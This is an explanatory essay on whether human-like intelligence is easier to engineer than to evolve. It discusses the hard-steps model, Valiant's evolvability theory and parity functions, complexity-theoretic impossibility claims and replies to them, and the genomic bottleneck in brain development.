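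The clever animals also share an ancestor, and luck in that ancestor would help all of them. Eyes, for example, evolved many times in very different forms, yet all of them use opsin proteins and some of the same regulatory genes, which were already present in the common ancestor of all animals with eyes. The wormlike ancestor of humans and octopuses could likewise have had an obscure trait, perhaps a way of organising nerve cells that happened to scale up well, that was both essential to intelligence and extremely improbable. Shulman lists this among the main possibilities still open. It is the most troubling one for designers, because they might copy what neurons visibly do and miss the detail that mattered.

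Convergence has also not produced human abilities in any other living species, but this may be weaker evidence than it looks that such abilities are hard to evolve. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool-user and driven many species to extinction. If the first technological species usually does this, most such species will be alone, however easily their abilities evolve.

### How many lucky steps?

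The timing of human evolution is another kind of evidence. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun's increasing heat will probably make it uninhabitable in somewhat more than a billion years. Humans therefore appeared about four-fifths of the way through the time available.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligent life is rare by comparing how long intelligence typically takes to evolve with how long a planet stays habitable. Nobody knows the first number. If it were far shorter than the second, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If the two were about equal, that would be a strange coincidence, since evolution and the physics of stars seem unrelated. Carter concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. If he is right, it never evolves on most habitable planets, and where it does, it tends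 to appear late.

He attributed the delay to a small number of "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the planet has. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, compared these steps to five locks that someone must open by trial and error within one hour, although the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In Hanson's example of a success, the last three locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. Their difficulties differ by up to a factor of a hundred, but the times are nearly the same because you hear only about the people who succeeded, and anyone who took much longer failed.

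The history of one lucky planet therefore can't tell us how hard each step was, though it does limit how many there were. If a planet completes n hard steps within its habitable lifetime T, the chance that it had already completed them by an earlier time t is (t/T)ⁿ. With 4.5 billion years gone out of 5.6 billion, seven steps give

(4.5/5.6)⁷ ≈ 0.22,

close to the 21% that Hanson calculated. With a hundred steps, the chance of finishing so early would be about 3 in 10 billion. A selection effect could hide a handful of extraordinary strokes of luck, but it could not have speeded up evolution at every stage.

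Hard steps also tend to be widely spaced. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated, and Shulman extends this to the whole period since the first primates. This supports the case for engineering, but there could still have been one very hard step near the end. Early dead ends can also go undetected. If a kind of nervous system that can never support human-level intelligence soon fills every niche on most planets, the timing of steps on the planets that escape this would look the same.

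In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) question whether there were any hard steps. They propose that humans came late because the Earth took a long time to become suitable for them, for instance to build up oxygen in its air. Living things changed the planet, and those changes determined what could evolve next, whereas Carter had treated biology and the planet as unrelated.

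On this view, an event that appears to have happened only once need not have been improbable. Other lines may have taken the same step and died out without leaving fossils, or the first to take it may have filled the niche and shut out later ones. Mills and colleagues give the example of the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plant cells. Biologists widely believed that complex cells had acquired these directly from free-living bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had independently acquired similar structures some 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, biologists would probably not recognise them as a second case.

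Mills and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people. All eight published lists of hard steps that they compare include the origin of *Homo sapiens*, while only one includes animal intelligence. They reply that most of the abilities behind human technology, such as tool use, communication and passing on learned behaviour, exist in other species to a lesser degree. Human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted it.

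The model still has defenders. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that life and the planet changed together and adds long delays to the mathematics. Oxygen, for example, built up only hundreds of millions of years after some bacteria began to produce it. With these delays, Watson estimates that there were only two or three hard steps. His strongest candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the complex cell, and he also considers the case for animal bodies with many types of cell.

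Telescopes may eventually help to settle the matter. Watson predicts that astronomers may find planets with air like the early Earth's, before oxygen built up, but probably none with air like today's. If oxygen-rich planets with life are common, his case for photosynthesis as a hard step would be much weaker. Engineers would learn less from such a discovery than biologists, because oxygen and complex cells came long before brains. Finding them elsewhere would not show how hard it was to evolve the first neurons, or to get from an animal like a crow to a human.

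## What learning theory proves about selection, learning and design

What selection can produce can be studied mathematically, without relying on the history of life on Earth. Computational learning theory studies which functions a learner can acquire from examples with a reasonable amount of data and time. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) extended this theory to evolution by treating selection as a restricted kind of learning. He wanted to know which mechanisms can arise in populations of realistic size, over realistic periods, without extraordinary luck.

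### Selection as a kind of learning

Valiant describes the conditions an organism meets by n variables, x₁ to xₙ, each of which is either high (+1) or low (−1). A variable might stand for whether a cell contains a certain protein. The ideal function f gives the best response to each combination of conditions, such as whether to make some further protein. The genome encodes a function of its own, r. The organism gains a point whenever r and f give the same response and loses a point whenever they differ. If D(x) is how often the combination x occurs, the average score, or performance, is

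Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x).

This is the correlation between the organism's function r and the ideal one. It is 1 if r is always right, 0 if r is right half the time and −1 if r is always wrong.

In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants of r, and each is scored on a sample of conditions. If any score clearly higher than r, one of those replaces it. Otherwise, either a variant that scores about the same replaces r, or r survives unchanged. Selection uses only the total score, and the conditions in which a variant went wrong do not guide the next mutation, because Valiant assumes that the relation between genes and behaviour is too complicated for mutation to exploit.

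He calls a class of functions evolvable if this process gets arbitrarily close to perfect performance, for every target in the class and from every starting point, with numbers of variants, experiences and generations that grow only polynomially. Examples of polynomials are n² and n³, where n is the number of variables. As n goes from 20 to 100, n² goes from 400 to 10,000, while an exponential such as 2ⁿ goes from about a million to about 10³⁰.

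Take 20 variables, with every combination of conditions equally common, and suppose that the best response is +1 exactly when x₁ and x₄ are both high. Valiant writes this rule as x₁x₄ and calls it a conjunction. A mutation can add a variable to the current rule, remove one or swap one for another. A rule with k variables then has 20 + k(20 − k) variants, which is never more than 120, so a modest population can try them all. Here is one route to the target, with a single mutation at each step:

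| Rule in the genome | How often it is right | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Always +1 | 1/4 | −0.5 |
| x₇ | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₁x₇ | 3/4 | 0.5 |
| x₁x₄ | Always | 1 |

The variable x₇ has nothing to do with the target, but adding it helps at first because it makes the organism respond less often. With 400 experiences for each variant, measured performance is usually within 0.1 of the true value, so improvements of 0.5 are easy to detect.

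Valiant proved that selection can reach every conjunction of this kind, and every rule of the form "x₁ or x₄", when all combinations of conditions are equally common. He also compared selection with a type of learner that Michael Kearns had defined, which uses no individual examples, only statistical queries that return the fraction of examples with some property. Any evolvable class can be learned from statistical queries, because a computer can work out each variant's score from a few queries and then imitate selection step by step.

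In 2008 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved that the evolvable classes are exactly those a learner can acquire from correlational queries, which measure only how well a proposed function correlates with the target. General statistical queries can also measure features of the conditions themselves, such as how often more than half the variables are high. This extra information matters when nobody knows in advance how common each combination of values is. Statistical queries are enough to learn conjunctions under any distribution, but Feldman proved in 2011 that no single scheme of mutation and selection in Valiant's original model can do the same.

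These results favour design, at least in principle. If a capacity is evolvable in Valiant's sense, a learning program with the same information about the target can also acquire it, using at most polynomially more computation. But a polynomial amount of computation can still be enormous, and the theorem doesn't rule out needing 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's estimate for all of animal evolution.

The theorem also covers only one stage of evolution, with one fixed target. Valiant suggests that complex organisms came from a long series of stages, in which the environment and the results of earlier stages happened to make each new target reachable. He calls this combination serendipitous, and his theorems do not predict it. Someone who thinks evolution's long search was necessary could therefore argue that the hard part was finding the right series of targets.

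### A target with no slope leading to it

Selection cannot reach the class of parity functions. A parity function has the value +1 exactly when an odd number of the variables in some set are high. Suppose the target uses x₁ and x₄, and a variant uses x₁, x₄ and x₇. The two functions agree whenever x₇ is low and disagree whenever it is high. Each happens half the time, so the variant's performance is 0. The same is true of any two different sets, because flipping a variable that belongs to only one of them always switches the functions between agreeing and disagreeing.

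Twenty variables have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible subsets. The right subset gives a performance of 1, and every other subset gives 0. A genome one mutation away from the right subset is no fitter than one with every variable wrong, so selection can't favor genomes that are closer to it until mutation produces the right one by chance.

Encoding some other kind of function in the genome doesn't help. For any function with values +1 and −1, the squares of its correlations with all the parity functions add up to 1. So it can have a correlation of 0.1 or more, in either direction, with at most 100 of the million possible targets. Valiant built on an earlier proof by Kearns to conclude that parity functions are not evolvable under any encoding when all combinations are equally common.

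They are easy to learn in another way. Write 1 for high and 0 for low, and let aᵢ be 1 if xᵢ belongs to the target's set and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then gives an equation,

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₂₀x₂₀ = y (mod 2),

where y is 1 if the target's value is +1 and 0 if it is −1. "Mod 2" means that only whether the sum is odd or even matters. There are 20 unknowns, and 30 random examples determine all of them more than 99.9% of the time. A computer can solve the equations by elimination, the method that schoolchildren use for two equations with two unknowns. With 20 variables, a computer could also try all million sets in a moment, but with 100 it would have to try about 10³⁰, whereas elimination would need a little over 100 examples and roughly a million simple steps.

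Elimination succeeds where selection fails because it uses the examples one at a time instead of averaging over them, and because somebody already knew that the target was a parity function and chose a method to match. That choice is an inductive bias that came from human understanding. But if a small fraction of the answers are wrong, the errors spread through the equations, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that copes with them.

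Machines can already compute parity, and few people would guess that an animal's survival depends on it. Valiant accepts that parity looks biologically unnatural and treats this as a prediction of his theory, since evolution could not have relied on a class of functions that it cannot reach. The limit on evolution also does not carry over to the learners it produces. Evolution could not have put an arbitrary parity function into our genomes, but people can learn one by solving equations.

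### Gradient descent has much the same trouble

Gradient descent gets far more information at each step than selection does, but for parity nearly all of it disappears. Let h(x) be the network's output and suppose that training minimises the average of (h − f)². The gradient for a single weight w is

2 · average of (h × g) − 2 · average of (f × g),

where g is how much the output h changes with a small change in w. Only the second term depends on the target, and it depends on it through a correlation. The rule about squares that blocked selection applies again. If g has an average square of 1, the typical size of its correlation with a parity function, across the million possible targets, is at most 1/√(2²⁰), or about 0.001.

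Training estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, with a random error of about 1/√B. To make the error as small as the signal, the batch would need about a million examples, as many as there are possible inputs. With 100 variables, the signal would be around 10⁻¹⁵ and would be lost in the rounding of ordinary computer arithmetic.

In theory, gradient descent can get around this. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that gradient descent on single examples, with a specially built network and starting weights, can learn anything that any efficient method can learn from examples, including parity. In 2021, Abbe and colleagues showed that what gradient descent can learn depends on how precise the gradients are relative to the batch size. With sufficiently precise gradients and small batches, it can use individual examples much as elimination does. With coarser gradients, it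 can do no more than a statistical-query learner. Networks in ordinary use lack these special constructions, so the 2020 proof is better evidence of what is possible than of what training will find.

The same work showed that gradient descent can always simulate statistical queries. Combined with Valiant's theorem, this means that some network trained by gradient descent can match selection on any evolvable class. But someone has to build that network, and the proofs do not provide one practical for vision or conversation.

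Valiant's model also leaves out much of real evolution, including sex and competition between organisms. Varun Kanade showed in 2011 that recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents, can greatly reduce the number of generations needed to evolve some classes of functions, though it requires a larger population. Artem Kaznatcheev argued in 2020 that evolution becomes exponentially more powerful when an organism's fitness depends on the others around it. Even in Valiant's framework, graded scores can give selection more information than right-or-wrong ones. The failure on parity applies to selection on a fixed target, and a richer environment could present organisms with easier targets.

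### A claimed proof that learning cannot produce a mind

Valiant's theorems concern particular classes of functions. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove something much broader, that it is infeasible to create human-like AI by learning from human data.

The argument uses some terms from the theory of computation. A problem is tractable if a computer can solve it in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. The class P contains the tractable yes-or-no problems, and NP contains those for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so if P and NP differ, no method can solve it efficiently in all cases.

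The problem that van Rooij and colleagues define, AI-by-Learning, gives an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, every advantage. She can draw as many pairs of situations and human behaviours as she likes from a distribution D, with no errors in the data. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. For each situation s, described by up to n bits, some set Bₛ of the possible behaviours B counts as human-like. She has to produce a program A, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, such that

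Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the score for picking behaviours at random, and ε(n) is a small margin that shrinks no faster than 1 over some polynomial in n. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random picking scores 1%. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n, which is also 1%, the program needs to be right only 2% of the time. She doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

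To show that this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. You can sample pairs (x, y) from some distribution, where y is a single bit, and you are guaranteed that one of two cases holds. Either an efficient program of at most a certain size predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size does better than guessing by more than a minute amount. You have to say which. Although the two cases are very different, Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that no efficient method can always distinguish them, given standard assumptions.

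Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia has an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. Here is how she could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, with invented numbers for how well the method works:

1. She feeds the pairs (x, y) to her method as if they were situations and behaviours.
2. If a perfect program exists, the method will sometimes find a program that beats guessing. Say it succeeds one time in ten and is then right 55% of the time. If she runs it 50 times, she has a 99.5% chance of at least one success.
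3. She tests each resulting program on 10,000 new pairs. Chance alone would move the score by only about half a percentage point, so 55% stands out clearly from 50%.
4. If one of the programs stands out, a perfect program exists. If none does, then almost certainly no program can beat guessing.

All of these steps are efficient. Since no efficient method for Perfect-vs-Chance exists, no efficient method for AI-by-Learning exists either.

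Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI that engineers produce in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may impress people but fails to approximate human behaviour. They extend this claim to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each already deals with an unlimited range of situations. Building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because engineers who could efficiently make all the pieces and put them together would have an efficient method for the whole.

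They also argue, more modestly, that calling human-like AI inevitable requires showing that a workable procedure exists and that somebody has it, which nobody has done. That seems right, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

### Whose behaviour is in the data?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found what he considers the central flaw. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper.

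He objects that D changes meaning. In the description of the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Step 1 above depends on this switch, because the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance need have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour well might learn nothing from these pairs, and then the remaining steps would not work. The proof establishes only that no efficient method can learn every pattern that looks learnable, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

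Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of images in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs used to train and test image recognition. The proof places no mathematical condition on D that would separate the two, so it would equally show that machines cannot learn to classify ImageNet, although they learned to do so in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. Guerzhoy agrees that neural networks have not solved image recognition in general, but one learnable task is enough to show that the proof cannot support a conclusion about a particular task.

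According to van Rooij and colleagues, present AI systems fail to beat chance by even the small margin that the theorem requires. But a chatbot asked for the capital of France is far more likely than a program that picks letters at random to give an answer that a person might give. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the margin has to hold as situations become more complex, which no finite test can confirm. That would protect the theorem, but then it could not be used to predict how a machine will do on situations of any particular size.

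Guerzhoy considers one attempt to repair the proof. The attempt starts from the fact that people can carry out algorithms by hand. Some algorithms, such as those that scramble data for security, have outputs that no efficient learner can predict from examples. If human behaviour includes such outputs, part of it cannot be learned efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that people need pen and paper for long calculations, and that learning may become much easier once the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave those steps out, the task is hard but not very interesting. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person had encrypted with a secret random key, so a machine's failure to do so would not count against its intelligence.

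He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. Settling the question either way would require describing the distribution of human behaviour precisely enough to prove theorems about it, and nobody knows how to do that.

The closest van Rooij has come to answering is a remark on social media, cited by Guerzhoy, that the proof restricts D to distributions a computer can sample efficiently. The proof does have this restriction, but it still allows a great many patterns that no person would produce. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature, reported a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This more careful version of the claim does not rule out a learner that starts with suitable assumptions.

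Van Rooij and Guest repeated the original conclusion in a 2026 article for psychologists, whose main text does not address Guerzhoy's objection. Much of the article is about explanation. Radboud University reports their comparison with tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone understood the cause. They are right that predicting behaviour is different from explaining it, but an engineer who wants a machine with a certain capacity may be satisfied with one that predicts accurately without explaining anything.

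### Why every learner needs a bias

The no-free-lunch theorems explain in general why we can conclude little about particular patterns from a proof about arbitrary ones. The same 20 variables have 1,048,576 possible inputs. If a learner has seen the correct answers for 1,000 of them, then for each unseen input, exactly half of the functions that fit those answers give +1 and half give −1. Averaged over all those functions, every learner therefore scores 50% on the unseen inputs, whether it is a huge neural network, a population of evolving programs or a coin flip.

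No method is better than any other across all possible worlds, so a learner that does well in our world must have an inductive bias that suits it. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns in every part of an image. This bias suits natural photographs and helps explain why the networks succeeded on ImageNet. He adds that a good model exists for any function a computer can compute, though no model is good for all of them.

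A machine does not need to cope with every possible world any more than a person does, so these theorems are not a reason to think that general intelligence is impossible, though people sometimes cite them as one. They also apply to evolution, so they don't favour search over design. If evolution gave animals biases that suit the world, those biases came from the world, through a very large number of lives and deaths. Engineers can get suitable biases from the same world by studying it, training on data from it or searching. Which of these methods needs the fewest resources for a given capacity is a factual question that the theorems don't answer.

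### Extraordinary luck, or P = NP

Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) gives another argument against claims of intractability. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or language users appeared through an exponentially unlikely event, which a selection effect could hide from us. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt a popular conjecture than to believe in a coincidence of that size. So anyone who thinks minds are physical should hesitate to use P ≠ NP to argue that building them is intractable.

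The argument works against someone who says that no feasible physical process could produce a language user. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, because the problem they analyse is imitating a distribution of human behaviour from samples. Evolution didn't solve that problem, since there were no humans to sample. Van Rooij and colleagues can therefore consistently hold that evolution produced minds on Earth and that learning from human data is a hopeless way to produce them again.

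The argument also uses "intractable" to mean "exponentially unlikely to happen even once", but intractability describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets larger. One kind of language user evolved on Earth, over billions of years, and a single success does not show how those resources would grow. The argument does support Valiant's starting assumption that a theory of evolution should explain complex mechanisms without relying on extremely improbable events.

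### Hard problems that people solve every day

A worst-case theorem shows that every efficient method fails on some inputs. It doesn't establish how common those inputs are or whether anyone will encounter them. Guerzhoy compares the claim about AI to calling one particular logic puzzle unsolvable because puzzles of that type are NP-hard in general. A computer can solve that puzzle quickly if each of its conditions involves only two variables.

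An even better example is Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest's 1992 proof, which *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts, that training a certain three-unit neural network is NP-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems in NP. The task is to decide whether any choice of weights will make the network classify a given set of examples correctly. Yandex's Alice AI model of 2026 has 80 billion trained weights, so it would have been a mistake to read the theorem as a forecast that training larger networks was hopeless. The model doesn't refute the theorem, because its developers were not trying to fit arbitrary examples perfectly with three units.

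The designer's choice of how a learner may express its answer can matter as much as the data. Valiant discusses rules that count how many of certain variables are high and compare the total with a threshold. Learning these rules is intractable under standard assumptions if the learner must state its answer with weights of exactly 0 or 1, but a well-known method learns the same rules efficiently if the weights can be fractions.

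According to *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026), everyday tasks such as planning and working out causes often correspond to NP-hard problems, yet people seem to do them quickly all the time. Van Rooij has proposed in her own earlier research that people can do this because they solve only restricted versions of these problems, in which some quantity is small enough to keep the work manageable. In the parity problem, for example, 100 variables give about 10³⁰ sets of variables that could matter. If you know that only two matter, there are 4,950 sets, and selection could try them all.

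If the general problem is intractable, the next step is to ask what restrictions human behaviour obeys and whether a learner could exploit them. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend this response when a theory of the mind needs an intractable computation. It is a good way to think about cognition, and it applies equally well to the engineer's problem, AI-by-Learning, although they do not apply it there.

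We can still learn something about brains from worst-case theorems. A theory that requires the brain to solve every case of an NP-hard problem exactly is almost certainly wrong, because brains have limited time. The theorems can also rule out a learner that works on every problem, and they can show which information a method fails to use, as they do for parity. But we can't use them to work out how much computation it took to produce a particular brain of a particular size in a particular world. When a problem is small, an exponential algorithm can take fewer steps than a polynomial one. At n = 20, 2ⁿ is about a million steps, while n⁵ is 3.2 million.

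### Uses that nobody can list in advance

All of these arguments accept that thinking is some kind of computation. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman rejected this in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They start from affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. A screwdriver drives screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. They argue as follows:

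1. General intelligence requires finding and using new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and no rule derives the next use from the ones already known.
3. An algorithm can work only with possibilities that someone has defined beforehand.
4. So no algorithm can find genuinely new affordances, though organisms do so constantly.

If they are right, AI cannot achieve general intelligence as long as it consists of algorithms. The crow Betty bent a wire into a hook, and on their view no program could do that in the relevant sense, even if it could copy her perfectly afterwards.

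The second premise is plausible. The third is the weak one, because an algorithm doesn't need a list of possibilities to reach them. A robot could try objects more or less at random on a stuck lid and remember what worked, even if its programmer had never thought of screwdrivers. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman can object that the programmer has still fixed what the robot senses, how it can move and what counts as success. But a person also has a fixed set of light receptors and muscles, and new uses for a screwdriver are new combinations of movements that those muscles could always make. The objection needs a reason why fixed equipment closes off new possibilities for a machine but not for an animal. Their reason is that organisms build and maintain themselves and so have goals of their own. This difference in where goals come from may be important, but it doesn't obviously stop a machine whose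 goals come from its programmer from finding a new way to open a tin.

*Why machines will never rule the world* and its sequel, the essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that engineers would have to model. According to the essay, the main theoretical objection is that brains are physical and computers can simulate any physical system, so a computer can do whatever a brain does. Defenders of this objection often also cite the universal approximation theorems, which state that a large enough neural network can approximate any function in a very broad class as closely as desired.

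The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the universal approximation theorems guarantee only that suitable weights exist. Blum and Rivest's result shows that finding them is a separate problem. The hypothesis that computers can simulate all of physics is also widely held but unproven. The case for impossibility has a gap too. A program can simulate realistic weather even though nobody can predict next month's weather. Similarly, engineers might build a machine that converses or solves problems without an exact model of any particular brain.

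Neither version of the impossibility claim supports the view that search will succeed where design fails. An evolutionary program is also an algorithm, with fixed ways of making and scoring variants. If no algorithm can find new affordances, running evolution on a computer would fail for the same reason as training a neural network, no matter how much compute it used.

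## What animals inherit and what they learn

An animal inherits its brain's design mainly through its genome, and genomes are small. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the chemical units of DNA. Each has four possible forms and so carries 2 bits, which makes the total about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares this to about an hour of streaming video.

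A list of the brain's connections would be far longer. Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a list of every connection's target needs

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

That is about 617,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every base pair helped to specify the brain. Zador, who rounds the figure up to a million, calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Its size depends on what one counts. *Lost in translation* uses an estimate of one bit per connection, which still leaves a roughly 17,000-fold gap.

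Some animals have no genomic bottleneck, because their genomes are large enough to list every connection between their neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a table of all their possible connections takes at most 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits. A mammal's brain has too many connections for its genome to list, so the genome has to contain wiring rules instead. A short rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" could wire up any number of neurons, though only in a simple, repetitive pattern.

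### What animals can do at birth

Zador argues that these inherited rules account for most of what animals do. He starts from the amount of data machines need. One system for answering questions about pictures trained on more than 10 million labelled examples, and a child asking a question every second, day and night, would need about four months to collect as many answers. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and other pioneers of deep learning concluded that children must rely on some powerful way of learning without labels.

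Zador doubts that this is the whole explanation, because many animals have almost no time to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and in an experiment, pups raised by mothers of another species still grew up to dig like their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives two more examples, newly hatched turtles that head for the sea and human fetuses that respond to face-like shapes.

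He also explains why selection would favor inherited skill. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If both end up equally capable, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. Selection favors learning when it leads to better performance in the end, or when the world changes too fast for genes to adapt. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit is.

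The burrowing experiment is good evidence that a complicated skill can be inborn. Generalizing from mice and spiders to people is harder because people, as Zador notes, spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. The inheritance that matters most for human abilities may be whatever makes learning fast. Rats have cells that become active at particular places, and pups form a map from these cells the first time they explore outside the nest. The ability to make maps is inborn, but the contents of each map are learned. Monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first see them, but they still have to learn to tell individuals apart.

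If this is right, comparing a network's training with a child's learning is misleading. A network that starts from random weights has to get from its data what the child gets from both evolution and experience. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for such training as "supervised learning". A machine's greater need for data is therefore weak evidence that its learning rule is worse than the brain's.

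### Squeezing a network through a small code

Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tested whether a short code could produce a network that works before it has learned anything. They used two neural networks. A large one did the task, and a small one, which stood in for the genome, generated the large one's weights. Each neuron in the large network had a label made of binary digits. Given the labels of two neurons, the small network output the strength of the connection between them. Training went round this loop:

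1. Train the large network briefly on the task, starting from random weights the first time.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's weights.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's approximations, and go back to step 1.

For handwritten digits, they repeated the loop 500 times. They then tested large networks that came straight from the small code, without further training.

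| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before any training | Accuracy of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on each task. Shuffling the weights generated for the digit task reduced accuracy to that level, so the code had captured where each weight belonged as well as the general spread of values. On the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold started out playing almost as well as a fully trained one.

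Compression had some useful side effects. Simulated cheetahs that learned to run from random weights often tumbled on their heads or slid on their backs, while those that started from a compressed code ran normally. On photographs, networks that started from a compressed code had a higher initial score but learned no faster than ordinary ones. A code for digits slightly slowed learning when the task changed to recognising clothes.

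These results show that engineers can find short codes for some simple tasks. They don't show how hard it is for evolution to find one, because Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent in both loops and updated the code with what the large network had learned. Animals have no known way to write what they learn into their genes. The largest compression was also about 170 times smaller than the gap that Zador calculated for the human brain.

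*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to parity, the problem that selection cannot solve in Valiant's model. The network read a stream of bits and reported whether the number of 1s among the last two, three, four or more was odd. It grew by adding a copy of the same module for each extra bit, and a small generator network produced the connections between modules. The networks reached 40 bits. Direct training had to set new connections for every added module, but the generator's parameter count stayed almost constant.

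This doesn't contradict Valiant's theorem. The researchers used gradient descent and knew which bits mattered. They added one bit at a time, so each new target was a small step from one the network had already reached. They supplied the helpful series of targets that Valiant thought evolution got by luck.

### Short to write down, hard to find

The genomic bottleneck could be good news for designers, because if the starting design of a human brain fits into less than a gigabyte, people might be able to write something equivalent. The 80 billion weights of Yandex's language model take up 160 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, more than 200 times as much as the genome.

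But a short design may have been very hard to find. A parity function of 100 variables, for example, takes only 100 bits to write down, but selection cannot feasibly find it. Selection had hundreds of millions of years and, by Zador's estimate, "countless quadrillions" of individuals to improve the brain's wiring rules. Many different genomes would presumably produce a working brain, so finding one was much easier than finding a single right answer, but nobody knows how much easier.

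Knowing how much of the genome concerns the brain would help estimate the length of the design, but there is no clean figure because most genes that neurons use also have functions elsewhere in the body. Only 1 to 2% of the human genome codes for proteins, and at 1.5% that is about 11 megabytes. This excludes the DNA that controls when and where cells use each gene, which probably matters a great deal for the brain's wiring. It also excludes the chemistry that turns a genome into a brain. A genome is short partly because a living cell supplies that chemistry, which a programmer would have to replace or do without.

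None of these figures measures how hard the search is. The deer mice may be better evidence, since closely related species differ so much in an inborn skill. *Neurogenomics and the role of a large mutational target* proposes that behaviour can evolve quickly because the genes involved in nervous systems are relatively large and so give mutations more places to act. If so, selection can adjust a working brain fairly easily, though finding the first working design could still have been hard.

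### One circuit with many uses

Neuroscientists have long suspected that the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, consists of many copies of one basic circuit. According to Zador, the areas for sight and hearing are wired quite similarly, apart from some peculiarities in each. A design based on a repeated circuit would be compact, because a genome could specify the circuit once and have it copied.

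In 2000, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT reported experiments on ferrets that support this. Surgery soon after birth had caused nerve fibres from the ferrets' eyes to grow into the pathway that normally carries sound. The part of the cortex that would have processed sound developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles. These cells formed a map like the one in the visual cortex, but less orderly. When light reached only the rewired pathway, the ferrets responded to it as something seen rather than heard.

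So the same piece of cortex can learn to process very different signals, which is encouraging for people who hope to design one learner for many capacities. The experiments are weaker evidence about the rest of the brain, and the less orderly map suggests that the areas are not fully interchangeable. Finding a circuit that works almost everywhere may also have taken an extremely long search. Zador dates the first vertebrates to about 500 million years ago and the basic organisation of the neocortex to about 100 million years ago, when the first placental mammals arose.

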